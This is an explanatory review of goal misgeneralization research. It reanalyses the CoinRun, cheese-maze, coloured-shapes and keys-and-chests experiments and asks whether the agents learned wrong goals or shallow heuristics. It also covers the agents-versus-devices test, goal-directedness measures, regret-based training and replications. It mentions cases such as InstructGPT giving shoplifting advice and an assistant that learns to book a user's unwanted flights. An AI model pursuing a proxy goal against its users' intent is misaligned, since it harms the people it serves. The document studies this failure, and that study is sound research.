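# Wrong Goals or Shallow Heuristics? Reanalyses of the Best-Known Cases of Goal Misgeneralization

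## The original cases and the two ways of reading them

Goal misgeneralization is a machine learning failure that occurs when a system trained with correct feedback meets a situation unlike those in its training (an out-of-distribution situation). The system keeps its skills but scores badly because it acts as if it were pursuing a different goal. The best-known case comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which a program has to reach a coin. In every training level, the coin was at the far right. When researchers moved the coin, the program ran past it, dodging obstacles, and continued to the right-hand end of the level.

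*Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021) described this experiment and three others like it. A revised version, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022), appeared at ICML, a major machine-learning conference. Both versions present the programs as having learned the wrong goal. Other researchers have since re-examined the same programs or trained close copies, and some of what they found looks more like habit than a goal.

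### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. At each time step the agent receives an observation, which in these games is the picture on the screen, and picks an action, such as a step or a jump. Its policy is the rule that maps observations to actions. The game then returns a new picture and sometimes a number, the reward. Formally, the reward is a function *R*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) of the situation, the action and the situation that follows. In CoinRun, the agent gets a reward for touching the coin.

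Training gradually adjusts the policy to increase the return, the sum of rewards over a whole game with later rewards counting for less: *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + … Koch and colleagues set γ to 0.999, so a reward 100 steps away is worth about nine tenths of an immediate one. Taking longer to reach a reward therefore slightly lowers the return, which matters in the fourth experiment below.

Their agents have an actor and a critic on top of a shared image-processing network. The actor chooses the actions. The critic estimates how much reward is still to come, and training uses that estimate to judge whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. Because the critic doesn't choose actions, the two can disagree. For example, the critic could put a high value on a coin that the actor walks past.

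All four games come from Procgen, a benchmark in which a program generates each level. This variety is meant to keep an agent from memorizing a sequence of button presses. Unless they state otherwise, Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. Test levels usually have new layouts but otherwise resemble the training levels. In theirs, Koch and colleagues also broke one regularity that had held throughout training, such as the position of the coin.

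The reward in CoinRun correctly captures the intended objective, which is to reach the coin. But as long as the coin sits at the end of the level, "go to the coin", "go to the end" and "keep moving right and jump over whatever is in the way" all collect it at about the same time. They earn about the same return, so the reward does not favour the first during training. The end of the level is a proxy, a feature that correlates with the reward in training but may not do so later.

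In the general case described by Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) in *Goal Misgeneralization*, two settings of a network's parameters both do well on the training data but behave differently on the test data. Which one training produces depends on the network's inductive biases (the kinds of solution that its design and training method favour) and on chance, such as the random starting values of the parameters. Koch and colleagues expect a network to be more likely to learn a proxy if the proxy is simpler than the true reward, gives feedback more often, or is easier to predict.

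### The four game experiments

**CoinRun** is a platform game in which the agent starts at the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin at the far right. When Koch and colleagues tested the agent with the coin in random places, it mostly ignored the coin and went to the end of the level, picking the coin up only when it happened to run into it.

The second game is a **maze with a piece of cheese** in it. Ordinarily the cheese lies at a random spot. Following a suggestion by Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, the team trained the agent only on mazes with the cheese in the upper right corner. Once the cheese could lie anywhere, the agent passed it by and went to the upper right corner as before. (One passage of the 2021 preprint has "lower right", evidently a slip, since its figure and the training set-up both have the cheese at the top.)

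In both of these games, the agent could identify the target by its appearance or its position, and it used position. The third experiment, a **maze with coloured shapes**, removes position as a cue. The reward in training was a yellow gem at a random spot. At test, each maze held a yellow star and a red gem instead, and the agent went to the star, except when it occasionally got stuck in a corner. This is not obviously a mistake, because neither object had been rewarded in training. Koch and colleagues call the result undesirable only on the assumption that someone wanted the agent to collect gems.

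**Keys and chests**, which Matthew Barnett first proposed, is a maze in which the agent picks up any key it walks over and uses one key to open each chest. Only opening chests earns a reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys. When Koch and colleagues reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to gather all the keys before it opened the last chest, though only half of them could be useful and the detour lowered its discounted return. In the other three games, some proxy matches the reward perfectly during training. Here, keys are a means to the reward, and their scarcity in training made it worthwhile to collect every one. The researchers compare this with human evolution, in which a taste for high-calorie food served our ancestors well but now leads to obesity.

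### What the researchers claimed

The conference abstract describes an agent that "retains its capabilities out-of-distribution yet pursues the wrong goal". In a capability failure, by contrast, the agent stops doing anything sensible. Langosco and colleagues also show an example of this in their conference slides, from a CoinRun agent whose visual input they had corrupted by changing the contrast. An agent that fails this way can cause accidents, but Koch and colleagues argue that a competent agent pursuing the wrong goal could do far more harm, and that the harm it can do grows with its ability.

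Both the idea and its first name are older than the experiments. Koch and colleagues credit Vladimir Mikulik with separating the two kinds of failure in 2019, and they took their own term, "objective robustness", from Hubinger's *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020). In that post, an agent's behavioural objective is whatever it appears, from its conduct, to be optimizing. An agent is capability robust if it still performs well on that objective in new conditions, and objective robust if that objective fits the one it was trained on. The 2021 preprint therefore used the term "objective robustness failures". By July 2022 the conference version had "goal misgeneralization" in its title, and that name has remained in use. In the abstract's definition of the failure, "the wrong objective" became "the wrong goal".

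In the preprint, Koch and colleagues borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, under which a system has a goal if describing it as pursuing that goal helps predict its behaviour. They do not assume that the agent represents the objective explicitly. The conference version adds a formal measure of how goal-directed a stretch of behaviour is, and the slides list "the policy is goal-directed" as a finding.

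Koch and colleagues also explicitly denied having shown mesa-optimization. Hubinger and several co-authors had introduced that term in 2019 for cases where a learned program itself searches over possible actions and weighs them against an objective of its own, much as a chess program tries out moves and scores the resulting positions. Koch and colleagues name this work as their main inspiration, but they regard learned optimizers as one special case of the problem, which they did not study. They avoided the better-known phrase "inner misalignment" partly because many readers would take it to mean that case. In the discussion under Hubinger's post, someone had asked him about a policy that is only a bag of heuristics yet reliably brings about interesting results. He answered that he probably would not count it as a mesa-optimizer unless the heuristics were guiding some sort of planning.

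Later in 2022, Shah and colleagues at DeepMind widened the set of examples. They repeated the CoinRun experiment with a different training algorithm and added cases from outside these games. In one, an agent has to visit coloured spheres in an order it does not know, while a partner that knows the order moves ahead of it. The agent learns to follow the partner. When the researchers swapped in a partner that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that one too and kept receiving penalties, although its inputs included its past reward. This case arose by accident in earlier work on cultural transmission. Another case involves no reinforcement learning. The researchers showed Gopher, a language model, ten worked examples of arithmetic problems with two unknown values each, in which the model asks for those values before it answers. When given 6 + 2, which has no unknown values,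 Gopher asked "What's 6?"

In *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, a summary for general readers, Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) distinguish these cases from specification gaming, where a system exploits a badly chosen reward. The distinction is not always clear. They list InstructGPT, a language model that gave detailed advice on shoplifting, only as a possible example, because its raters were told to put helpfulness first and may well have preferred such advice. Shah and colleagues also warn that they deliberately constructed many of their examples, so the collection is little guide to how often the failure happens when no one sets out to produce it.

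One of their toy cases clearly contains a wrong goal. An assistant learns to book flights for a user, Alice, by finding weights for cost, number of stops and night travel that reproduce her past choices. Her true weights are −1, −5 and −3. In both training choices she took the only non-stop flight, which was a night flight, over two flights with a stop. The weights 1, −5 and 2 reproduce those choices just as well, because both sets penalize stops heavily enough to decide the choice. Alice's weights give the three flights on the first list scores of −10, −12 and −13, and the other set gives them 9, 1 and 3, so both favor the first flight. An assistant that learns the second set will later book her expensive night flights. Its goal consists of three weights and a rule to maximize the weighted sum, so anyone can read it directly. The game agents are networks with a great many parameters, and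 in the original experiments almost the only evidence for a goal is where the agent goes.

### A wrong goal, or habits that look like one

The behavior of the agent that ran past the coin can be read in two ways. On the first reading, the agent has a coherent goal, a single stable target that explains its choices across situations, and that target is the end of the level. It should then be able to reach the end of a level with an unfamiliar shape by whatever route is available. On the second reading, the agent has no target. It has learned responses that happened to earn reward, such as pressing right and jumping when a saw comes near, and in a CoinRun level these responses take it to the far wall.

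These habits can take different forms. An agent with a direction habit tends to move one way regardless of what is there. One with a location bias tends to go where the reward used to be. One with a context-triggered policy pursues different things depending on features of the situation, without ranking those things in any fixed order.

Both readings predict the run past the coin, and both appear in the 2021 preprint. Koch and colleagues call it "clear" that the agent has learned to reach the far right end of the level. They suggest that the agent learned this instead of pursuing the coin because it is simple in terms of actions, since the agent just moves as far right as possible. They also classify CoinRun and the cheese maze under "action space proxies", with the agent substituting "move right" for the reward. Reaching the end and moving right require the same behavior in an ordinary level,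 but they would require different behavior in a level that doubled back on itself.

The main argument for the goal reading is that the agents are competent. A program that copes with enemies and pits in levels it has never seen is not replaying a memorized route. But the habit reading is compatible with all of that skill, since it rules out only that the skill serves a target. The cheese maze is harder to explain as habit. To reach the upper right corner of an unfamiliar maze, an agent has to turn where the walls let it, sometimes away from the corner, so moving in a fixed direction will not get it there. Keys and chests is a problem for the goal reading, because it is unclear what the goal would be. Koch and colleagues propose "collect as many keys as possible, while sometimes visiting chests", which is closer to a description of the behaviour than to an objective. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization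 via Minimax Regret* (2025), which uses the same task to test a training method, concedes that a proxy goal is difficult to define there and instead counts the keys the agent carries.

Part of the dispute is about what "goal" means. If a goal is whatever description predicts behaviour well, a reliable habit of moving right may qualify, and the habit reading does not contradict the preprint. Retellings tend to drop this qualification. For example, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) presents CoinRun as an agent that "in fact" learned "go to the end of the level". More importantly, the argument that this kind of failure is especially dangerous depends on a stronger sense of "goal", in which an agent keeps pursuing its target when circumstances change and uses its abilities to reach it. An agent with a rightward habit also misses the coin despite a correct reward, but there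 is much less reason to expect it to overcome new obstacles on the way to the wrong place.

The original experiments could not settle this, for much the same reason that training could not settle what the agent would learn. Koch and colleagues cite a known result that, in any one fixed environment, infinitely many reward functions may fit an agent's behaviour. They were describing the agent's position with respect to the true reward, but a researcher watching the agent is in the same position. They also cite a partial remedy from Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh, observing the same agent in environments that work differently. For the agent that runs past the coin, that means levels in which moving right no longer leads to the far wall.

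## What it takes to call a learned behaviour a goal

Testing an agent on new levels can show whether it learned a goal or a habit only if each interpretation predicts specific behaviour on those levels. Researchers use several terms for what an agent has learned, and some imply much more about the agent than others.

### Behavioural objectives, goals and habits

A behavioural objective is the weakest description, because it only sums up what an agent did. Langosco and colleagues write it as a reward *R′*, which differs from the training reward when the agent misgeneralizes. For the agent that ran past the coin, *R′* might reward reaching the right-hand end of the level, or reaching a tall, left-facing wall like the one at the end of every training level. Langosco and colleagues accept that other objectives may explain the same runs, and need only one plausible proxy that does.

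A coherent goal has to apply to choices nobody has observed. The flight-booking assistant has one because its three weights rank any two flights, regardless of what else is on the list, so they determine what it will book next month.

A habit of moving in one direction involves no target. An agent that has only learned to move right will keep moving right after it passes what an observer took to be its target, as the CoinRun agent did when the researchers let it walk through the end wall.

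A location bias, like the mouse's pull towards the upper right corner, involves a particular place. An agent that starts to the right of its favoured place has to turn back to get there, whereas a habit of moving right would carry it further away. But a bias is only a tendency, and other things in the level can outweigh it. If the mouse always chose the corner over the cheese, or chose the cheese only when it was nearer by some fixed margin, one set of trade-offs would describe its behaviour and its location bias would amount to a coherent goal.

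A context-triggered policy pursues targets but has no fixed ranking of them. The agent in keys and chests may have such a policy. It occasionally goes after the keys it already holds, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen, and spends the rest of the game trying to collect them. This is easier to explain if the sight of a key triggers the behaviour than if the agent values having keys.

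Langosco and colleagues list "directional proxies" and "location proxies" among the kinds of goal misgeneralization, so in their usage a habit of moving right is enough to count as a wrong goal.

### Agents and devices

The conference paper contains a test, added late in the project, that is meant to separate goal-directed policies from others. David Krueger, who joined after the 2021 preprint, proposed basing the definition on a method from *Agents and Devices* (2018) by Orseau, McGill and Legg.

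The method starts from two ways to describe any system that takes inputs and produces outputs. A device description gives the rule that turns inputs into outputs, and an agent description gives the function that the system optimizes. Which is better depends on the system. For a falling stone, "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain the parabolic path, while Newton's laws predict it directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's go program, only reacts to the position on the board, but a mechanical description of it would be a huge list of weights, while "it wants to win at go" is short. So a system can count as an agent even if it does no planning, which matters here because the CoinRun and maze agents are also networks without memory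 that map the current picture to an action.

Orseau and colleagues turn the comparison into a calculation. Take a trajectory τ, the record of what the system saw and did. List the goals that it might have, and for each goal *R* work out how probable τ would be if the system pursued *R* with occasional mistakes. The average of these probabilities, weighted by how plausible each goal was beforehand, is the agent mixture:

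*P*(τ | agent) = Σ *w*(*R*) · *P*(τ | *R*), summed over goals *R*

Doing the same with a list of rules *d* gives the device mixture:

*P*(τ | device) = Σ *w*(*d*) · *P*(τ | *d*), summed over rules *d*

If both kinds of description start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the system is an agent as *P*(τ | agent) / (*P*(τ | agent) + *P*(τ | device)).

Langosco and colleagues then define goal misgeneralization by two conditions. The policy must get low reward in the new environment, and *P*(τ | agent) must on average exceed *P*(τ | device) on the trajectories it produces there. The second condition is meant to exclude capability failures, which also produce low reward.

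Orseau ran the test for them in a grid of 20 by 20 squares. The candidate goals were the accessible squares, all weighted equally. The candidate devices were rules that depend only on the kind of square directly ahead (empty, wall, start or goal). The table gives the results for four kinds of trajectory. In the two middle columns, a lower number means a better fit.

| What the policy does | −log *P*(τ \| agent) | −log *P*(τ \| device) | Probability of "agent" |
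|---|---|---|---|
| Walks to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Walks to the usual place although the goal has moved (goal misgeneralization) | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders at random unless it meets a memorized path (capability failure) | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Walks to the goal wherever it is (robust) | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The results match what the definition requires, but they show less than the four-digit probabilities suggest. The researchers scripted all the trajectories rather than taking them from trained networks, and designed the misgeneralizing ones to match what they had seen their maze agents do. So the 0.9999 in the second row means that a goal describes a shortest path to a fixed square better than a rule based only on the next square. Such a rule was unlikely to do well because it doesn't take account of position in the grid. For the wandering policy,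 with its 0.0674, both descriptions fit badly, and the device mixture fits only slightly better. Orseau and colleagues found the same in 2018 with a system that moved at random for 100 steps, which their test classified as a device with probability 0.92. A "device" result can therefore mean simply that no goal fits, without identifying any particular habit.

Langosco and colleagues ran the test only in this grid, not on CoinRun, the cheese maze, the coloured shapes, or keys and chests. They call the definition "practically limited" because it is hard to say in advance how plausible each objective is and because the computation quickly becomes intractable in large and complex environments. Under that definition, the other four cases count as goal misgeneralization only if the second condition holds, and the researchers judged that from how the agents behaved.

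### A worked example: the corridor

A small example shows what we can and can't learn from the comparison. Suppose an agent can go left or right and, whatever it has learned, takes the wrong action 5% of the time. One hypothesis is that it has the habit "always go right", and the other is that it has the goal "reach the right end".

If the agent is in a straight corridor that ends ten steps to the right, and it takes ten steps right, each step has a probability of 0.95 under both hypotheses. The whole run then has a probability of 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, under both. The run is therefore no evidence for one hypothesis over the other, and a thousand more like it would add none. An ordinary CoinRun level is close to this case.

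In a folded corridor, the shortest path to the right end might take ten steps, three of them to the left. If the agent follows that path, the goal hypothesis still gives each step a probability of 0.95. The habit hypothesis also gives 0.95 to each of the seven rightward steps, but it counts the three leftward steps as mistakes, with a probability of 0.05 each. The rightward steps cancel, so the likelihood ratio is (0.95 / 0.05)³ = 19³ = 6,859 in favour of the goal. If the two hypotheses were equally likely beforehand, the goal hypothesis now has a probability of about 0.9999.

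But "always go right" is a very crude habit. A less crude one, "go right, and detour round any wall in the way", also predicts the three leftward steps if a wall forces them. It too gives the run a probability of 0.95¹⁰, so the ratio falls from 6,859 to 1.

The richer rule is more complicated, so one might give it less weight in advance. If it gets 1% of the weight among devices and the crude habit gets 99%, the device mixture assigns the observed behaviour a probability of about 0.006, almost all of it from the richer rule. The evidence then favours the goal by about 99 to 1. On routes of this kind, however long, it can't favour the goal by more than 100 to 1, because the richer rule matches the goal step for step and starts with 1% of the weight. The evidence for a goal can therefore be overwhelming, good or nil, depending on which heuristics the observer allows and how much weight they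 get.

The 2018 experiments contain a real counterpart, a trajectory that runs along the walls of a grid. Orseau and colleagues explain the path with the rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right", and their test classes the system as a device, though they remark that one might be tempted to describe it as wanting to avoid walls. They could get this result because their devices choose each move from the square ahead and the last move. This allows more than 10¹⁴ different rules, but none that could keep track of a general heading through a long detour.

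The difficulty remains even if we admit every rule that a computer could follow and give longer rules less weight. One of those rules is a program that takes a goal and works out the best moves, so any agent can be redescribed as a device whose rule is longer by a fixed amount. The agent description therefore can't gain more than a fixed factor over the device description, however long the observation lasts. This is the general form of the 100 to 1 limit above. Orseau and colleagues also consider penalizing rules that take long to compute, but everything may then start to look like an agent, because the penalty doesn't apply to the agent description's planning. They suggest a handicap for agents to compensate.

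The choice of goals matters just as much. In another of the 2018 trajectories, the system heads for one coloured balloon, turns before reaching it and goes to a green one. If an agent has to keep the same goal throughout, the device description fits better, with a negative log-likelihood of 64.5 against 92.1 for the agent description. If the agent can occasionally change goals, its figure drops to 30.3 and the agent description fits much better. A context-triggered policy can behave in much the same way, so whether it passes as an agent depends on how freely the observer lets agents change goals. Passing would not show that it has a single stable goal.

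The comparison is still useful because the folded corridor refutes the crude habit. Another change to the level could separate the richer rule from the goal. For example, if the agent started to the right of the end point, the goal would predict a turn to the left and the rule would not. Each such test rules out particular heuristics, and the strength of the case for a goal depends on which heuristics have been ruled out.

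### Prediction or representation

Orseau and colleagues accept that the answer depends on the observer, and call their result a subjective probability. Like the 2021 preprint, they follow Dennett's intentional stance. If a goal is whatever best predicts behaviour, there is no further fact about whether the CoinRun agent has one. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, summarise the stance as the claim that there is no observer-independent truth about whether a system is a goal-directed agent.

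MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, base a numerical measure on the same idea. The measure is how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal, at whatever level of competence fits best, than by assuming that it chooses at random. In their example, a mouse sees cheese to its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best goal-based prediction gives its choice an average log-probability of −0.50 and a random guess gives −0.69, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always avoids the cheese gets the same score, because the measure depends on how systematically the mouse responds to the cheese, not on whether it approaches or avoids it.

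Random choice is an easy baseline to beat. If the agent in the straight corridor has exactly ten steps to reach the end, always going right is the only optimal policy, so an agent with only that habit gets the highest possible score for the goal of reaching the right end. MacDermott and colleagues' measure is therefore poorly suited to the dispute about CoinRun, where the competing explanation is a habit, not random movement.

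*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) gives the observer even more freedom. It treats the stance as optional, holds that there are generally many ways to interpret one system as an agent, and questions whether behaviour can distinguish agents from non-agents, even in principle. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026), by contrast, argues against the view that talk of goals is only a useful "as if". It contends that anyone who takes Dennett's criterion seriously should treat the usefulness of describing a system as an agent as at least good evidence that it is one. This doesn't settle the question for the game agents, because the dispute is over whether describing them as having goals is more useful than describing them as following a good heuristic.

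The rival view is that a goal has to be an internal representation of the target that the system uses to choose its actions. One reason for this view is that behaviour in any limited set of levels fits more than one goal. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) give two more reasons in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. An agent may pursue a target but lack the skill to reach it, and a system with the wrong goals may behave well when that serves those goals.

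Arghal and colleagues collected evidence of this kind from GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, as it found its way through grid mazes that it could see in full as text. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from the model's internal activations whether each square held the agent, the goal, a wall or open space. The best probes were right for roughly 70% of squares and placed the agent and the goal within about two squares of their true positions. The researchers then used the resulting map to check whether moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the model's own inaccurate map, which behaviour alone could not show. On average, 58% of the wrong moves were right on that map. They conclude that many of the failures came from a poor map and were no sign that the model had stopped pursuing the goal.

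The experiment does not show that the system uses the representation to choose, which is the second half of the requirement. When the researchers altered the activations directly, the model's choice of move changed only if they altered all layers at once, and they leave open whether the representation causes the choice. The model's moves also agreed with the real maze somewhat more often than with the decoded map, so the map is at best an imprecise version of the information the model relies on. Likewise, finding a representation in a game agent, such as the cheese-tracking channels in the maze network, is not enough to show that it amounts to a goal.

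Rajcic and Søgaard (2025, *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*) reject both the behavioural and the representational accounts as objective measures. They argue that the behavioural account has a problem of granularity. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece, any piece, something to stave off hunger, or cheese now but not later, and its run fits all of these. They object to the representational account because different systems can implement the same goal in different ways, and because part of a goal may lie outside the system. A mouse may be searching for cheese while it is only aware of searching for something yellow. They also cite work on mice whose brain cells tracked progress through a task without the animals needing an explicit representation of the goal.

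Their one experiment is weaker than their arguments. They trained up to 1,000 simple linear networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and a second classifier could not predict from a network's weights which task it had learned. This experiment compared the raw weights of many separate networks. Looking for a target in the activations of one network is a different problem, and may well be easier.

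The granularity problem is real, but it hardly affects the cases discussed here. Researchers don't need to know whether the CoinRun agent's goal is the end of the level or the last square before it. They can distinguish either goal from a habit of moving right by testing the agent on a folded level. The behavioural account is adequate as long as researchers test the agent in situations where the competing descriptions predict different behaviour. Evidence about internals becomes important when they can't do that, because there are too many situations to try or trying them would be dangerous.

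### A formal theory that leaves the question open

Formal work since then has not required more than the behavioural sense. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* describes policies that behave "as if" in pursuit of a proxy goal. It distinguishes the problem from learning "shortcut policies" by emphasising shortcut reward functions, but its definitions do not refer to anything inside the agent.

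They start with two reward functions, the true goal and the proxy, and sort levels by whether a policy can be optimal for the proxy but not for the true goal. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal, as in a maze with the cheese in the corner. It is *C*-distinguishing if some policy optimal for the proxy falls short of the best possible true return by more than *C*. The danger arises when distinguishing levels make up a small share α of the training levels but a larger share β of the deployment levels.

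The first theorem concerns ordinary training, which maximizes average return and in practice stops within some ε of the optimum. If α is no larger than ε, some policy within that margin is optimal for the proxy in deployment and loses more than β*C* of the true return. For example, suppose returns run from 0 to 1 and 1% of training mazes have the cheese away from the corner. A mouse that ignores the cheese loses at most 0.01 of average return, so training that stops within 0.01 of the optimum may produce this mouse. If 90% of the mazes in deployment are distinguishing with *C* = 0.5, it loses more than 0.45 in deployment. The theorem proves only that such a policy can exist, and the paper explicitly does not model the inductive biases that would make it likely.

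The second theorem covers training that minimizes regret, the gap between what a policy earns in a level and the best that any policy could earn there. An adversary picks the levels that make this regret largest, so a mouse that ignores the cheese will keep meeting mazes with the cheese elsewhere. A policy that comes within ε of the minimum is guaranteed to come within ε of the best true return in deployment, on any mix of levels the adversary could have chosen.

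In the paper's cheese-in-the-corner experiments, ordinary training went wrong unless at least about 10% of training mazes were distinguishing, while the regret-based methods needed 1% or less. But in keys and chests, one regret-based method did worse than ordinary training when it had to estimate the best attainable return from scores that agents had already achieved.

Both theorems apply to any policy, whether it looks up moves in a table, follows a direction habit or plans towards a stored target. This helps with prevention, because the designer can train the behaviour away without knowing which kind of policy produces it. But it also means that an agent can misgeneralize in the paper's sense without having a goal in any stronger sense. The experiments count an agent as pursuing the proxy if it gets a high proxy score in distinguishing levels. In a maze whose corner is easy to reach, an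 agent with only a habit of turning towards the corner could also get a high score.

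## CoinRun: reaching the end of the level or a habit of moving right

In an ordinary CoinRun level, heading for the end and moving right look the same. Langosco and colleagues tried to separate them by measuring the value that the agent's critic gave to different scenes and by building levels in which the agent could walk through the end wall.

### The critic's values and the permeable wall

In a training level, the coin gives a reward of 10, so at a discount of 0.999 per step a good critic should output about 9.05 when the agent will touch the coin in 100 steps and about 9.90 when it will touch it in 10. Training rescales the rewards, so the network's actual outputs are on a different scale, but the value should still climb as the agent nears the end. If there is no coin at the end and the agent will never turn back for one, the correct value is close to zero, even right beside the wall.

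Langosco and colleagues ran the critic on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin in view. Its average value estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no significant difference at any stage. So the critic had learned what the end of a level looks like, and it overestimated the reward there whenever the coin was somewhere else. Training could not have corrected this, because every training level had its coin at the end.

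An average over many images can hide a small effect, and the team's heat maps, which show how strongly each pixel influences the critic's output, suggest the coin may have one. The end wall lit up at least as much as the coin, but the coin also lit up occasionally. Because the maps gave some odd results, such as buzzsaws that seemed to raise the value, the researchers used only the size of the influence, not its direction. They concluded that the wall seems to matter more and that the coin may still matter somewhat.

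The critic's values suggest that the wall is the target. If the actor shared that target, the agent should stop at the wall, or turn back after overshooting it. In the levels with a permeable wall, the agent reached the wall 114 times and kept moving right through it every time, so the true rate of stopping is probably below 3%. In a typical run, the critic's value estimate peaked around step 35, when the agent was just to the left of the wall, and the agent then moved past that spot. "Move right" therefore describes the actor's behavior better than "reach the wall" does.

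The actor and the critic can come apart because of how training uses the critic's estimate to judge each action. In its simplest form the judgement is

δ = *r* + γ*V*(*s′*) − *V*(*s*)

where *V* is the critic's estimate, *r* the reward for the step, and *s* and *s′* the situations before and after it. A positive δ makes the action more likely in future. Suppose a step to the right raises the estimate from 9.0 to 9.1. Then δ is 0.999 × 9.1 − 9.0, or about 0.09, and the actor becomes a little more inclined to move right. This happens all the way along the level, so the actor can do well by moving right and dealing with obstacles, without ever recognising the wall. The critic has a harder job. To predict the reward it has to estimate how far away the end is, and the look of the wall is a good clue.

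Now suppose the estimate falls from 9.9 to 7.0 once the agent is past the wall. Then δ is about −2.9, which would discourage the step that took it there. But the agent never took such a step in training, because touching the coin ended the level first. Nothing corrects the actor after training, so the disagreement persists. Langosco and colleagues call what the actor learned a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy".

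The permeable wall doesn't show whether the agent has a goal or a habit, because an agent with the goal of getting as far right as possible would also walk through it. The result is also weaker evidence than it seems that the agent doesn't steer by the wall, because the agent had never had to stop. An agent that steered by the wall might overshoot because stopping had never earned it a reward, and once through, it would have had to recognise the wall from the other side to return to it.

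### Does a visible coin attract the agent at all?

A policy that ignores coins will still run into a fair number of them, so Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would touch a coin that was invisible to it. The agent trained only on end-of-level coins missed coins less often than this baseline predicts, which suggests that it did not ignore them completely.

One explanation is that the coin attracts the agent, but only weakly, so the agent usually moves right instead. If so, the agent does more than follow a habit of moving right, and one could ask how large a detour it would make for a coin.

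Part of the gap could also come from how the researchers count failures. They define goal misgeneralization as missing the coin *and* reaching the end of the level, so a run in which the agent misses the coin and then falls into lava does not qualify. If the invisible-coin baseline counts every run that misses the coin, the agent's figure would be lower even if the coin did not attract it. A coin in the middle of a level, which the agent never saw in training, might also disturb its movements. A badly timed jump changes the chance of hitting the coin, whether or not the coin attracts the agent.

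Shah and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison in their replication at DeepMind, using the V-MPO algorithm and a network with memory. They tested the agents on levels with moved coins, and again in a version of the game where the coin was invisible. The average reward, taken over ten training runs with 1,000 games each, was nearly identical. Because they compared total reward, a game in which the agent died without the coin scored zero in both conditions, so the counting problem doesn't arise. They conclude that their agent got its coins by running into them on the way to the end.

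This is better evidence about whether coins attract agents than the gap in the original experiment is. It doesn't prove that coins had no effect on the original agents, since those agents had a different algorithm and no memory. But if coins did attract them, the attraction was too weak to stop them from running past most coins that were not in their way.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) made a different comparison in *CoinRun*. They trained an agent with the original training procedure and tested it on 50,000 new levels with the coin in random places. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. Their baseline was an unlearned policy that ignores the screen and switches at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving right and down. This policy got the coin 55.50% of the time.

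After 200 million steps of training, the agent's lead over random rightward movement was 3.63 percentage points. If the baseline also played about 50,000 levels, the lead is more than ten times its standard error, so it isn't sampling noise. Armstrong and colleagues think the whole lead could plausibly come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. An agent that survives longer gets through more of the level and so runs into more coins.

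That seems right, and if the random policy often dies or gets stuck, as one would expect, skill alone might have produced a lead even larger than 3.63 points. The trained agent may skip some coins that the random one would hit, perhaps because it jumps over obstacles more cleanly. But one number isn't enough to separate the effect of surviving longer from the effect of taking a different route. That requires a policy with the same skill and no sight of the coin, as in DeepMind's invisible-coin test. The scores also can't be compared directly with those in the original paper. Armstrong and colleagues note that their scores differ a good deal from those of Langosco and colleagues, and that a member of that team confirmed that the two papers use different baselines.

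The individual runs are more informative than the average. In one, the agent reaches the right-hand wall and keeps jumping against it, with the coin visible behind the agent. Armstrong and colleagues take this as clear proof that the agent follows the reward "go to the right". But an agent with a habit of pressing right and jumping would behave the same way.

They also provide a useful control, though that was not their main purpose. The paper demonstrates ACE, a proprietary algorithm from Aligned AI, where Armstrong works. The ACE agent first explored 50 levels with moved coins, without receiving any reward. From these levels, ACE built two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. One version of the agent then maximised the average of the two. For the other, a person chose the correct candidate from a pair of pictures, and the agent trained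 on that candidate for another 100,000 steps.

| Policy | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random rightward moves | 55.50% |
| Standard trained agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, average of the two candidate rewards | 65.42% |
| ACE, after one human choice | 71.70% |

In the level where the standard agent stays stuck at the wall, the ACE agent turns round and fetches the coin. Its extra training was 0.05% of the original 200 million steps. Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization requires that the agent could have pursued the intended goal in the new situation, and it counts an agent as capable if a little further training brings out the behaviour. On this evidence, the standard agent was close to being able to go back for coins, but its training had never required it to. However, even the best version of the ACE agent missed more than a quarter of the coins, and because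 ACE is proprietary, other researchers can't easily check what caused the improvement.

### How little it takes to change the outcome

Langosco and colleagues also trained a series of agents, varying the share of training levels in which the coin was placed randomly. Agents misgeneralized far less often when that share was only 2%, or about 2,000 of 100,000 levels, and larger shares reduced misgeneralization further.

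It is surprising that 2% is enough, because an agent that ignores the coin loses so little reward. Armstrong and colleagues' agent missed about 41% of the randomly placed coins. If 2% of training levels have such coins, a similar agent would miss the coin by ignoring it in about 0.8% of training levels. This estimate is rough because the two papers score differently, but it suggests that losing less than 1% of the available reward was enough to change what the agent learned. The threshold probably varies between games. In the cheese mazes of *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, ordinary training needed about 10%.

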